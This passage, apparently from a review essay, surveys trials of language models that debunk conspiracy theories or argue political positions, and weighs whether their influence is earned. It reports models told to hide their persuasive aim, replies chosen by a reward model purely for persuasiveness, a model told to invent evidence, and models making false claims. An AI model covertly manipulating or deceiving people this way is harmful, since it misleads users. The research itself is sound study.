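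The 16.8 and 12.3 point figures, and the study's results for particular groups and topics, all predate the correction. *Science* had not published an erratum with new values when the corrected data appeared. These numbers aren't reliable to the first decimal place, and neither are results that only just reached significance, such as the one for people who considered their theory extremely important. The main effect is more secure because it also has support from later trials that don't depend on the faulty dataset.

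### New trials

The closest replication is the second experiment in *Just the facts*, which used GPT-5.2 and had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 among the 336 people who discussed their theory with the model, and by 1.4 points among the 203 in the control group, who talked about an unrelated topic. The difference between the groups, adjusted for starting beliefs, was 13.1 points, or 0.88 SD. Of those who began above the midpoint and discussed their theory, 23.1 percent finished below it, compared with 1.5 percent in the control group. The effect was about the same size as in the 2024 study, which used GPT-4 Turbo, a far less capable model.

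A harder case is a theory so new that nobody has had time to refute it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials involving such theories. The first began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, but within a week half of Americans had heard the claim that the attack was staged. Of the 789 people in the trial, 472 held a conspiratorial view of the event. Participants either discussed it with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for at least five rounds, talked with the same model about cats and dogs, or read a list of 15 facts with links to news reports.

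Belief fell by 7.0 points more in the debunking group than in the group that talked about pets (0.38 SD), and by 5.6 points more than in the group that read the list. After the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the researchers preregistered their analysis plan and repeated the trial with 1,042 believers and a newer version of Gemini. This time, belief fell by 7.5 points more in the debunking group than in the pets group (0.37 SD), and by 6.5 points more than in the list group. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model generated the false claim that he had not been murdered, presumably because the killing was too recent to be in its training data. The researchers kept these conversations in the analysis, but excluding them did not substantively change the results.

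In the Trump trial, the model had few facts to use. Compared with conversations about older theories, it relied less on evidence and more on advising caution while little was known, asking questions and recommending credible sources. The conversations did not raise trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there hardly was one. People seem to have become less sure of their theory without adopting another, which is probably the right response to an event that nobody yet understands.

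The ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, has published a preregistered trial on antisemitic conspiracy theories. These should be especially hard to debunk, since prejudice may drive the belief, and religious, ethnic and political identities often support it. The 1,224 participants talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or took part in one of two control conditions. Debunking lowered belief in the theories and, among people who had begun with an unfavorable view of Jews, made that view more favorable. Refuting a claim about, say, control of the banks gives people only an indirect reason to like Jews better, but if the claim was part of why a person disliked them, dropping it should soften the dislike.

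The main evidence on claims of fraud in the 2020 election is still the 10.6-point change in the original study. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, tested a single three-round conversation on that theory alone. ChatGPT challenged the claims of 15 people, and another 10 were in the comparison group. With only 25 people, the trial can't count for much against the larger ones, whether or not its result was null. A trial of this size would detect a true effect of 0.8 SD only about half the time, and one of 0.45 SD less than one time in five.

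Brendan Nyhan ran two independent replications with students at Dartmouth College. Their independence matters because Costello, Pennycook and Rand were co-authors on the original study, *Just the facts* and the two assassination trials, so the way they recruit or screen participants could affect all of those results. However, Retraction Watch gives no sample or effect sizes for Nyhan's replications.

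| Trial | Model | Fall in belief beyond control | SD effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment (original estimate) | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8 points | 1.15 |
| Same study, second experiment (original estimate) | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.3 points | 0.79 |
| Same study, less attentive sample (original estimate) | GPT-4 Turbo | 11.0 points | 0.53 |
| *Just the facts*, second experiment | GPT-5.2 | 13.1 points | 0.88 |
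| Costello and colleagues, attack on Trump | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 points | 0.38 |
| Same study, Kirk assassination | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 points | 0.37 |

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average effect of 0.45 SD across nine trials, less than half the 1.15 SD that made the original study famous. The figure comes from the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review of randomized trials that Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released in November 2026.

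Some of that gap depends on which SD is used to standardize the effect, because the original study admitted only believers, whose starting ratings were close together. In the first experiment of *Just the facts*, the SD of the ratings was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it, when ratings could fall anywhere on the scale. The same 13-point fall is 0.83 SD when divided by the first figure and 0.53 SD when divided by the second. But the assassination trials also found smaller effects in points, so the rest of the gap is probably real. For a new theory, a new sample and a different model, 0.45 SD is a better guess than 1.15 SD.

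### Paid volunteers

All participants in the trials in the table were Americans who had signed up to take online surveys. Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that such people may differ from believers who never take surveys, people in other countries, and those who attend conspiracy events or belong to conspiracy groups. They also thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot.

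In both experiments of *Just the facts*, the researchers used a language model to classify people as believers, based on whether what they had written expressed a conspiracy belief. Fewer than half of the people who reached this screening in the first experiment passed it. About four in five passed in the second, where the researchers gave the model a more inclusive definition. Some of these participants may have had only a vague suspicion until they had to write it down for a survey, and people like that should be easy to persuade.

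The researchers can answer part of this. Average belief before the conversation was above 80 out of 100 in both experiments, and the effect was smaller but still present among people who said the theory mattered a great deal to them. The original study also found an effect in its less attentive sample. But the trials did not include people who would never open the survey, so for them the results show at most what a conversation might do if it took place.

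Payment also affects the openness test, because a participant who leaves may lose money. Even so, 32 people in the Trump trial dropped out of the debunking group, compared with three in the pet group and none among those who read the facts. If those who left were the ones most annoyed by the arguments, the remaining participants would make the conversations look more effective than they were. The researchers therefore counted everyone who left as unchanged. They also tried a stricter correction, which removes the most extreme results from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have lost the same share. After the second correction, the debunking conversations still had an advantage over the pet conversations, but their advantage over the list of facts became too uncertain to rule out zero.

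### Pleasing the researcher

Participants who have just read three long arguments against their theory can guess that their second rating is supposed to be lower. Some may lower it without having changed their minds, which psychologists call a demand effect. The usual control group doesn't rule this out, because a conversation about dogs creates no such pressure.

In the report on the assassination trials, Costello and colleagues reply that earlier research found demand effects to be a negligible problem in anonymous online experiments. They add that participants would hardly remember, a month or two later, what the researchers had hoped for. Both points help, but neither is specific to a conversation in which a model argues one side for several minutes.

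Comparisons are more convincing when the AI's aim is obvious to every participant. In one condition of *Just the facts*, the researchers announced beforehand that the AI would try to change people's minds. If participants were reporting less belief to please the researchers, the announcement should have made the drop larger. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the announcement and 10.9 without it, a difference well within chance. But participants may have worked out the aim without being told, so the announcement might have had little effect. In another condition, the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. It still told people that the theory was false, so its aim was just as plain, but belief fell by only 3.8 points.

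The assassination trials included a similar comparison. People who read the 15 facts had first read a passage on the importance of accurate information, so they almost certainly knew the study was trying to correct their beliefs. They still changed their beliefs less than people who talked with the model. In the Trump trial, trust in the official explanation didn't rise, though participants trying to please the researchers would presumably have raised that rating too.

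Politeness therefore can't account for most of the effect, although it may account for a few points. Evidence of what people do afterwards would settle the matter, but the trials have little of it. In the second experiment of the 2024 study, people in the treatment group said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promote their theory, but their willingness to join a protest in support of it didn't change significantly. These are stated intentions, which participants can adjust to please the researcher as easily as they can adjust belief ratings.

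### Theories that nobody discussed

Participants in the first experiment of 2024 rated the 15 standard theories again at the end. Average belief in the theories they had not discussed with the model fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Among theories that participants had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group, a difference of about 6 points.

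This result is puzzling if earned influence requires a person to weigh good reasons. Someone who has spent eight minutes discussing the moon landing has heard nothing about vaccines, yet their view of vaccines has changed. Either the change follows from what they learned about the moon landing, or they had no reason for it.

It could follow quite respectably, because people often hold several theories on the same basis. Suppose a woman believes two theories because she heard both on one podcast. She is 80 percent sure that the podcast is reliable. If it is, she thinks each theory has a 90 percent chance of being true, and if it isn't, 20 percent. Her confidence in each theory is then

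0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

Now a model gives her good evidence against the first theory, and her confidence in it drops by 17 points, to 59 percent. She should also trust the podcast less. If she follows the probabilities through, her confidence in the second theory falls by about 7 points, from 76 to about 69 percent, even though nobody has mentioned that theory. This is close to what the study found. The fall would be larger or smaller with other starting numbers, but a spillover of this size is not in itself a sign of bad reasoning.

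The conversation may instead have left people generally doubtful, or feeling that conspiracy theories are embarrassing, so that they lowered all their ratings. The average drop in belief would look the same under either explanation. Researchers could tell the two apart by testing whether doubt spreads only between connected beliefs. If it does, the woman should lose confidence in another story from the same podcast, but not in one she read about in a court record, and she should be able to say why. Someone who had become generally doubtful would lower both ratings and struggle to explain either.

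The assassination trials also tested whether the effect carried over to a later event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found an armed man on one of his properties. Participants who had discussed the first attempt with the model had about half the odds of the comparison groups of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. The model can't have given them evidence about the second attempt, but it had urged them not to draw conclusions while little was known, and that advice applied just as well to the new event. Participants seem to have understood the advice and applied it to a new case, as the grasp test requires.

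The next trial did not clearly repeat this result. About a month after the Kirk trial, the researchers asked the same participants about a recent attack on a Mormon church in Michigan. In the preregistered analysis, the debunking conversation made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about the attack (0.5 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 3.3). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the survey. People whose conspiracy beliefs about Kirk had fallen further believed later theories slightly less, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive because such people may differ from the rest in other ways. The Trump result came from a trial that was not preregistered and had only 270 returning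 believers, so the evidence that people learn a general lesson is weak for now.

### Conspiracies that really happened

Some conspiracy theories are true. In the MK Ultra program, for example, the CIA secretly drugged people in experiments on mind control. If the conversations lower belief in false theories but not in true ones, their effect depends on whether a theory is true, as it should if the change in belief is earned.

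In the 2024 study, about 26 of the 2,190 participants (1.2 percent) named a theory that was unambiguously true. Those who discussed a true theory with the model believed it 6.5 points more afterwards than the control group did, but the interval runs from −39 to 52. A drop of 39 points would mean that the model was better at talking people out of truths than out of falsehoods. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model strengthens or weakens belief in true theories.

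The researchers also compared true and false theories directly and found a difference of 20.6 points, with an interval from 8.0 to 33.1. Oddly, this difference was estimated much more precisely than one of the two effects being compared. This is probably because the comparison used the whole sample to estimate how much ratings vary, which is safe only if ratings from the couple of dozen people with true theories vary about as much as everyone else's, and they may not.

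Even a solid result would leave open whether the participant or the chatbot had told true from false. Semafor's reporter tried the chatbot on Operation Northwoods, a Cold War proposal to commit terrorist acts against Americans to build support for a war on Cuba. Some people believe that the government carried it out. The chatbot agreed that there was evidence of the plan, then argued against that belief by pointing out that no such killings had taken place. A person who came away believing in the plan but not the killings would be right about both, but the chatbot would have separated the true part from the false part for them. Like a patient whose doctor reads the clinical trials, they would hold a belief that depends on the truth only as long as their adviser's does.

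When an event is new, the model may be no better able than the participant to judge what happened. In the days after the attack on Trump, its strongest argument was that there was no evidence of a plot. It could have made the same argument if there had been a plot that nobody had yet uncovered. The advice to wait would have been sound either way, but the fall in belief would not have depended on whether there was a plot.

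A fair test would give the model an equally strong reason to argue against true and false beliefs, so that its own judgment no longer helped the participant. That test would need many more than 26 people with true beliefs. The researchers instead had models argue for conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*).

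## Trials on candidates, policies and moral questions

In most of the conspiracy trials the model argued for the right answer, so it is hard to tell whether people's beliefs changed because the model was right or because it argued well. Trials on political questions separate these two explanations, because researchers choose which side the model argues and can have it argue the opposite side with other people.

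### 707 political positions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind, with three experiments on adults in the United Kingdom. The team collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Nineteen models argued for 707 positions, which the team balanced between left and right. One position was that the country should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

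Participants rated a position from 0 to 100 on three questions: whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea (with the scale reversed), and whether it would have good consequences. They explained their view in writing, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and answered the three questions again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most of the control group talked with a model about a nonpolitical topic, such as cats or office work.

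The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially opposed the position. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did.

The system prompt instructed the model to persuade people who disagreed and to make those who already agreed agree more strongly. It also included the instruction "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them." Participants knew from the consent form that they might talk with an AI, but they learned its aim only afterwards. These conversations therefore fail part of the openness test, although participants could leave more easily than in most such trials.

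### Training a model to persuade

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Post-training then shapes how it responds to people. Hackenburg and colleagues used two methods to give some models extra post-training aimed only at persuasion.

One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. To find good examples, the team predicted each participant's final rating from their first rating, the issue and their background. They then kept about 9,000 conversations after which people had moved further than predicted. Training on these added only 0.3 points to the effect, which could easily be chance.

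The more successful method used a second model, called a reward model, to choose among replies. The team trained this model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would be from what had been said so far. At every turn of a live conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. With two open models from Meta, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3.

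The smaller of these, Llama 3.1 8B, gained the most. Its effect rose 51 percent, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, which made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so more people could use the technique. The 51 percent gain is not typical, since commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. This may be because their drafts were too similar to give the reward model much choice.

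Choosing replies in this way is very close to manipulation as Klenk defines it. The reward model selects whichever reply it predicts will persuade, whether or not that reply gives the person a good reason. A selected reply may still contain an excellent argument, but only because such arguments sometimes persuade people.

Model size mattered less than post-training. Among models given the same training for conversation, using ten times as much computation in the original training made a model 1.8 points more persuasive. Across all models it added 1.6 points, so a model trained with 100 times the computation of the largest model in early 2025 would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the team believe the two were the same size and differed only in post-training.

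Personalization added even less. The team tried giving the model a participant's first rating and written reasons, fine-tuning it on conversations with personal details such as age and party, and giving the same details to the reward model. Together these methods added 0.4 points on average to an effect of 8.5, and none added as much as one point. Every model could already read and answer what the participant wrote during the conversation, as the debunking models did, so these figures measure only the benefit of knowing more about the person beforehand.

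### Counting the claims

The instructions made a larger difference. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight prompts, including a basic one that only told it to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt told it to lead with the most compelling evidence, cite studies and experts, and concentrate on facts the person probably didn't know. Across the experiments, the information prompt moved people 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the basic prompt's 8.3.

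The team measured information density by counting the checkable factual claims that the model made in a conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 such claims from the models' messages. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their average counts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87). The table gives results from the third experiment.

| Prompt | What the model should rely on | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the basic prompt |
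|---|---|---|---|
| Information | New facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 points |
| Mixed | Any combination of the strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Debate | Many kinds of argument, with rebuttals | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic | Its own choice | 4.3 | 0 |
| Storytelling | Other people's experiences | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Norms | Agreement among similar people | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Moral reframing | The person's own moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
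| Deep canvassing | Listening first, then evidence | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more movement. The norms prompt was an exception. It produced almost as many claims as the debate prompt but persuaded less than the basic one, perhaps because many of its claims were about what other people think rather than about the policy. This is mildly encouraging for the reasons test, since it suggests that citing many figures isn't enough to persuade people.

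To estimate how much density explains overall, the team predicted the number of claims for each combination of model, training, prompt and personalization, then tested how well those predictions accounted for people's final ratings. Density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across conditions, and 75 percent among models with a commercial developer's own post-training. These figures compare conditions, so they don't explain why one person changed their mind and another didn't.

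The results also don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers randomized the prompts, and a prompt changes much more than the number of claims. For example, a model that cites six studies also sounds more expert than one that tells a story. The same pattern appeared when the team replaced the count with participants' agreement that they had "learned a lot", but people can feel that way after hearing false claims.

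### More claims, fewer of them true

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with the human fact-checkers' (a correlation of 0.84). The average rating was 77, and 81 percent of claims scored above 50, the team's threshold for calling a claim accurate. The percentage of accurate claims varied widely between models, as shown below.

| Model | First experiment | Second | Third |
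|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 40 | – | – |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 67 | – | – |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 74 | – | – |
| Qwen1.5 72B, developer's chat version | 82 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 71 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74 | 77 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 83 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 85 | 80 | 89 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | – | – | 76 |
| GPT-4.5 | – | 70 | 81 |
| Grok-3 | – | – | 69 |

Among models given the same training for conversation, larger ones were more accurate, but this pattern didn't hold among commercial models. GPT-4.5 was less accurate than the much older GPT-3.5 in the second experiment. GPT-4.5 also scored 11 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, so small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is more accurate than another.

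The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. GPT-4o became 3.5 points more persuasive between August 2024 and March 2025, while its share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 percentage points. Selecting replies with a reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but barely made them more persuasive.

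The information prompt had the largest effect. Each cell below gives the average for the other seven prompts, then the figure for the information prompt, all from the third experiment.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
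| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Someone who talked with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the information prompt heard roughly 17 accurate claims instead of seven, and ten inaccurate ones instead of two. They probably couldn't tell which were which. The prompt didn't ask for anything false, so most of the inaccurate claims look like sincere model errors, meaning false claims that a model makes without instructions to deceive and without representing them as false.

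David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". He argues that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of good ones. The results are consistent with this. Grok-3 made the most claims and the most errors under the information prompt, but persuaded less than GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o.

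Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conditions statistically, accounting for both the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. In the third experiment, each claim was associated with a 0.31-point increase in persuasion, less 0.30 points if the claim was inaccurate. Taken literally, this means that accurate claims persuaded people and inaccurate ones did almost nothing, which would strongly support the truth test. But the experiment included only four commercial models, and Grok-3 may have been both less accurate and less persuasive without one causing the other, since a weak model can make factual mistakes and also argue badly.

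In a more direct test, the team told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points smaller than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. But its share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The model apparently made up little more than it had with the ordinary prompt, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well made-up evidence persuades.

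Finally, the researchers estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most persuasive model, training, prompt and personalization. They used part of the data to predict which 500 conversations would be the most persuasive, then measured how far the participants in them had moved. The effect was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent across all conversations.

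### Three elections and a ballot measure

Attitudes to candidates should be harder to change than attitudes to policies, because voters have often spent months getting used to their choice. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this in the run-up to three national votes: the American presidential race of 2024, and the Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

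Among more than 2,300 Americans, models arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and models arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the models moved the other side's voters about 10 points. The American effects may have been smaller because voters there had already heard a lot about both candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which information moved voters more when they knew less about a candidate.

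Even in the United States, these effects are larger than those political scientists usually find for video advertisements, though the advertisements were tested in other experiments with other participants. The team also found large effects on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, an issue on which far fewer people would have had a settled opinion.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. These conversations were therefore much more open than the British ones, and they still changed people's minds. This fits the debunking trial in which announcing the model's aim made little difference. Evidently, a model can persuade people who don't mistake it for a neutral adviser.

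Lin and colleagues checked the conversations for 27 persuasion strategies and found that the models relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence, not on sophisticated psychological techniques. When the researchers forbade the model to use facts and evidence, it became far less persuasive. Arguments about policy were more persuasive than arguments about a candidate's personality.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, question that last comparison. Forbidding a model to use facts may make its answers worse in general, for instance because it can no longer answer a simple question. Some of the drop in persuasion might therefore come from clumsy conversation rather than missing facts. The objection is fair, and it applies to any experiment that disables part of how a model normally talks.

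In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, warns that political persuasion by AI can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'", even when the models are instructed to be truthful. The models may have learned from political writing in which false claims were more common on the right, or the sources used to check the claims may treat the two sides differently. If the first explanation is right, two campaigns could give the same model the same instruction to be truthful, and one would still leave its voters with more false beliefs.

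### Newer models and a conflicting result

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. The issues were whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The researchers measured the share of people who took the model's side afterwards, so an effect of 20 points means 20 more people in every 100 took that side. This effect can't be compared directly with a 20-point shift on a rating scale.

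In August, four models argued for the lower tuition and raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The models also did better than an advertisement against the minimum wage increase, but the advertisement's figure came from an earlier study because a technical fault showed participants a blank page.

In November, everyone who talked with a model heard it argue against their own view, while a control group had no such conversation. The effect was 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. In one conversation, Claude declined to persuade the participant and discussed both sides instead. Otherwise, the models almost always did as instructed.

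These experiments also used the information prompt from the British study, word for word, but this time it gave no overall advantage. In November, it raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but it lowered Gemini's slightly and cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. When Chen and colleagues had another model rate the conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers was not clearly linked to how far people moved. Calls to action, such as urging the participant to phone a representative, had the strongest link. That may simply be because these calls came once participants already seemed convinced.

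Higher information density therefore doesn't always make an AI more persuasive. It explained a lot about how persuasive the models of early 2025 were across hundreds of issues, but the later experiments covered only two, both of which Americans have argued about for years. People may have already heard most of the relevant statistics. Or GPT-5 may have offered plenty of evidence without being told to, so the instruction only made its writing duller. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but they weaken the claim that facts are always what persuades people.

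### The instruction sets the direction

In the conspiracy trials, participants mostly moved toward the truth. In the election trials, the same kind of conversation moved some people toward Harris and others toward Trump. The direction depended on the researchers' instructions to the model, not on new evidence about the candidates.

This bears on the truth test. If a question has a right answer and people are equally ready to accept a case for either side, they are like the undiscerning listener described earlier, and their new beliefs are only as reliable as the person who chose the side. The two American effects differed, at 3.9 and 1.5 points, but that doesn't show that voters could tell the better case from the worse one, because different voters heard each case and one group may have held its views more firmly.

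Good reasoning can move people in opposite directions, however, because most political questions involve trade-offs, with good reasons on both sides. A higher minimum wage raises some people's pay and may put others out of work. A supporter who has never thought about the jobs has something to learn, and so does an opponent who has never tried to live on $7.25 an hour. If each hears what they have been missing, both can be right to move toward the middle.

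The reply works best for Chen and colleagues' second experiment, in which the models always argued against the participant's position. It works less well for the British trials, where the model also tried to persuade people who already agreed with the position it was arguing for. Those people may have heard some new arguments, but mostly for the side they already knew better.

Even good reasons should persuade a listener less if the speaker was told to find them. Suppose a voter thinks a policy is equally likely to be good or bad. An impartial source would mention a certain kind of strong point in its favor 60 percent of the time if the policy is good and 30 percent of the time if it is bad. Hearing such a point doubles the odds that the policy is good, so the voter should go from 50 to 67 percent. A model instructed to argue for the policy searches for such a point, and finds one 95 percent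 of the time if the policy is good and 80 percent if it is bad. Hearing the same point from this model should move the voter from 50 to only about 54 percent.

The British participants couldn't make this adjustment properly because nobody had told them the model's aim. The participants in the election trials could, but we can't tell from the size of the effect whether they adjusted enough. A better experiment would let each person talk with an advocate for one side and then an advocate for the other. People who respond to the overall balance of reasons should reach about the same view whichever advocate they meet first. This design would also come closer to the ideal Argyle describes, in which voters consider reliable information about many positions.

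### Moral judgments

Many of these policy questions are partly moral. Whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition depends on what it would cost and how many would enroll, but also on what a state owes people who grew up there without permission. The 20-point effect in August 2025 probably includes some change in moral judgment, but the survey measured only support for the policy, so the size of that change is unknown.

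Experiments with moral dilemmas measure the judgment more directly. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got advice both for and against it. They then gave each of 767 Americans one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge. Before answering, each participant read advice from ChatGPT for or against the sacrifice.

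Participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if they had read advice in favor of it, even when they knew the advice came from a chatbot. Yet 80 percent said the advice had not influenced their judgment. Everyone had the same dilemma and the same adviser, so the difference came from which of the chatbot's two answers a participant happened to see.

These participants read a short text and couldn't question it. A conversation might do better, since people can raise objections or ask how a principle applies to another case. But it might just be more persuasive, as it was in Britain. In the later experiments with moral advice, adding reasons to a recommendation made little or no difference to how many people followed it, but in political conversations the content of the argument clearly matters. The two findings are compatible if people defer quickly on an unfamiliar dilemma but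 want arguments before they change a political opinion they have held for years.

Moral arguments in conversation have had mixed success. The moral reframing prompt in the British experiments was an instruction to find out what a participant valued and present the policy as serving it. Models given this prompt persuaded people less than models given no strategy. This is slightly disappointing for the test of earned influence, because a judgment people reach from their own values has a better claim to be theirs than one based on 20 unfamiliar statistics. In the American experiments, models without the information prompt appealed to moral values more and to sources less. GPT-5 was most persuasive without that prompt, but Chen and colleagues didn't randomize the moral appeals, so other differences between the prompts could explain the result.

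### Errors that a fact-check can't settle

A fact-checker can establish what the minimum wage is and how many workers earn it, but nobody can mark a model's conclusion about whether to raise it true or false in the same way. The model can still be wrong about such questions, and not only by citing false statistics.

Suppose a model argues against the increase by citing a study in which a similar one reduced employment. Even if the study exists and the model reports its result correctly, the model would be wrong to present the result as settled if other good studies found no reduction. An economist could identify this mistake about the evidence without taking a view on whether the government should raise the wage. Hackenburg and colleagues' accuracy score would probably miss it because, like the fact-check in the 2024 debunking study, it covers each claim separately.

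The model may also get the reasoning wrong. Perhaps the study covered a town with much lower wages, so its result doesn't apply to the whole country. Or the model may go from "this would eliminate some jobs" to "this would be unfair" without defending the step. Calling it unfair requires a view about how to weigh lost jobs against higher pay. Someone who would weigh them differently has no reason to accept that claim, but may accept it anyway if it appears among a dozen figures and sounds like another finding.

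On purely moral questions, inconsistency is often the clearest sign of error. If ChatGPT recommends the sacrifice in a trolley problem to one person and condemns it when another asks about the same case, at least one answer is wrong or, if there is no right answer, both are too confident. Researchers can detect this inconsistency without knowing the right answer, by asking the same question many times and varying only details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the asker's apparent politics.

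A model that an operator has told to argue one side needs a different standard, because treating the two sides inconsistently is part of its job. Not every omission by an acknowledged advocate should count as an error, but it is reasonable to examine how the advocate responds when the listener brings up the other side. If a participant asks whether any studies disagree, a model that says no when such studies exist has made a factual mistake, and one that changes the subject has withheld a reason the person asked for.

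## Trials that isolate what changes minds

A debunking conversation combines facts, a patient tone, a lot of text, and a speaker that many people consider knowledgeable. Any of these could be changing people's minds, so several teams have run trials that vary one feature and keep the rest the same.

### Removing the facts

The first experiment in *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the debunking conversation with GPT-4 on 1,297 participants. In one version, the researchers asked participants to debate the model, and in another they told participants beforehand that the model would try to change their minds. In a third, the model had to keep its explanations short, and in a fourth it had to offer factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief fell in all four. The only version with no statistically detectable effect was the one in which the model had to persuade people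 without counterevidence.

The effect survived when the researchers removed the persuasion and kept the facts, but mostly disappeared when they did the reverse. The two results are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Chen and colleagues objected to the election trials on the grounds that a model forbidden to use facts may simply converse badly. That could explain why belief hardly moves without facts, but not why it still moves when the model does little except supply them.

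The researchers also classified the persuasive strategies in each conversation and looked for a mediator, a step through which the conversation has its effect. Reasoning-based tactics were the only significant mediator. This is weaker evidence, because the model's tactics depend partly on what the participant says, and someone who asks about evidence is likely to get more of it. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the model's rational, evidence-focused approach. They may be right, but the trolley experiment showed that people aren't always good judges of what influenced them.

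People changed their views more if they scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own views. This is what we would expect if the arguments are good and people are weighing them. A better test would be to give the same people bad arguments, which should change their views less than other people's.

### Asking questions instead

In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that offered no facts. In street epistemology, a questioner asks people how they arrived at a belief and how reliable their method was, without arguing against the belief. The chatbot asked participants why they believed a conspiracy theory and then what doubts they had about it. Two other groups did a writing task without a chatbot, one listing their reasons and the other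 their doubts. All three groups rated the theory lower afterwards, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance.

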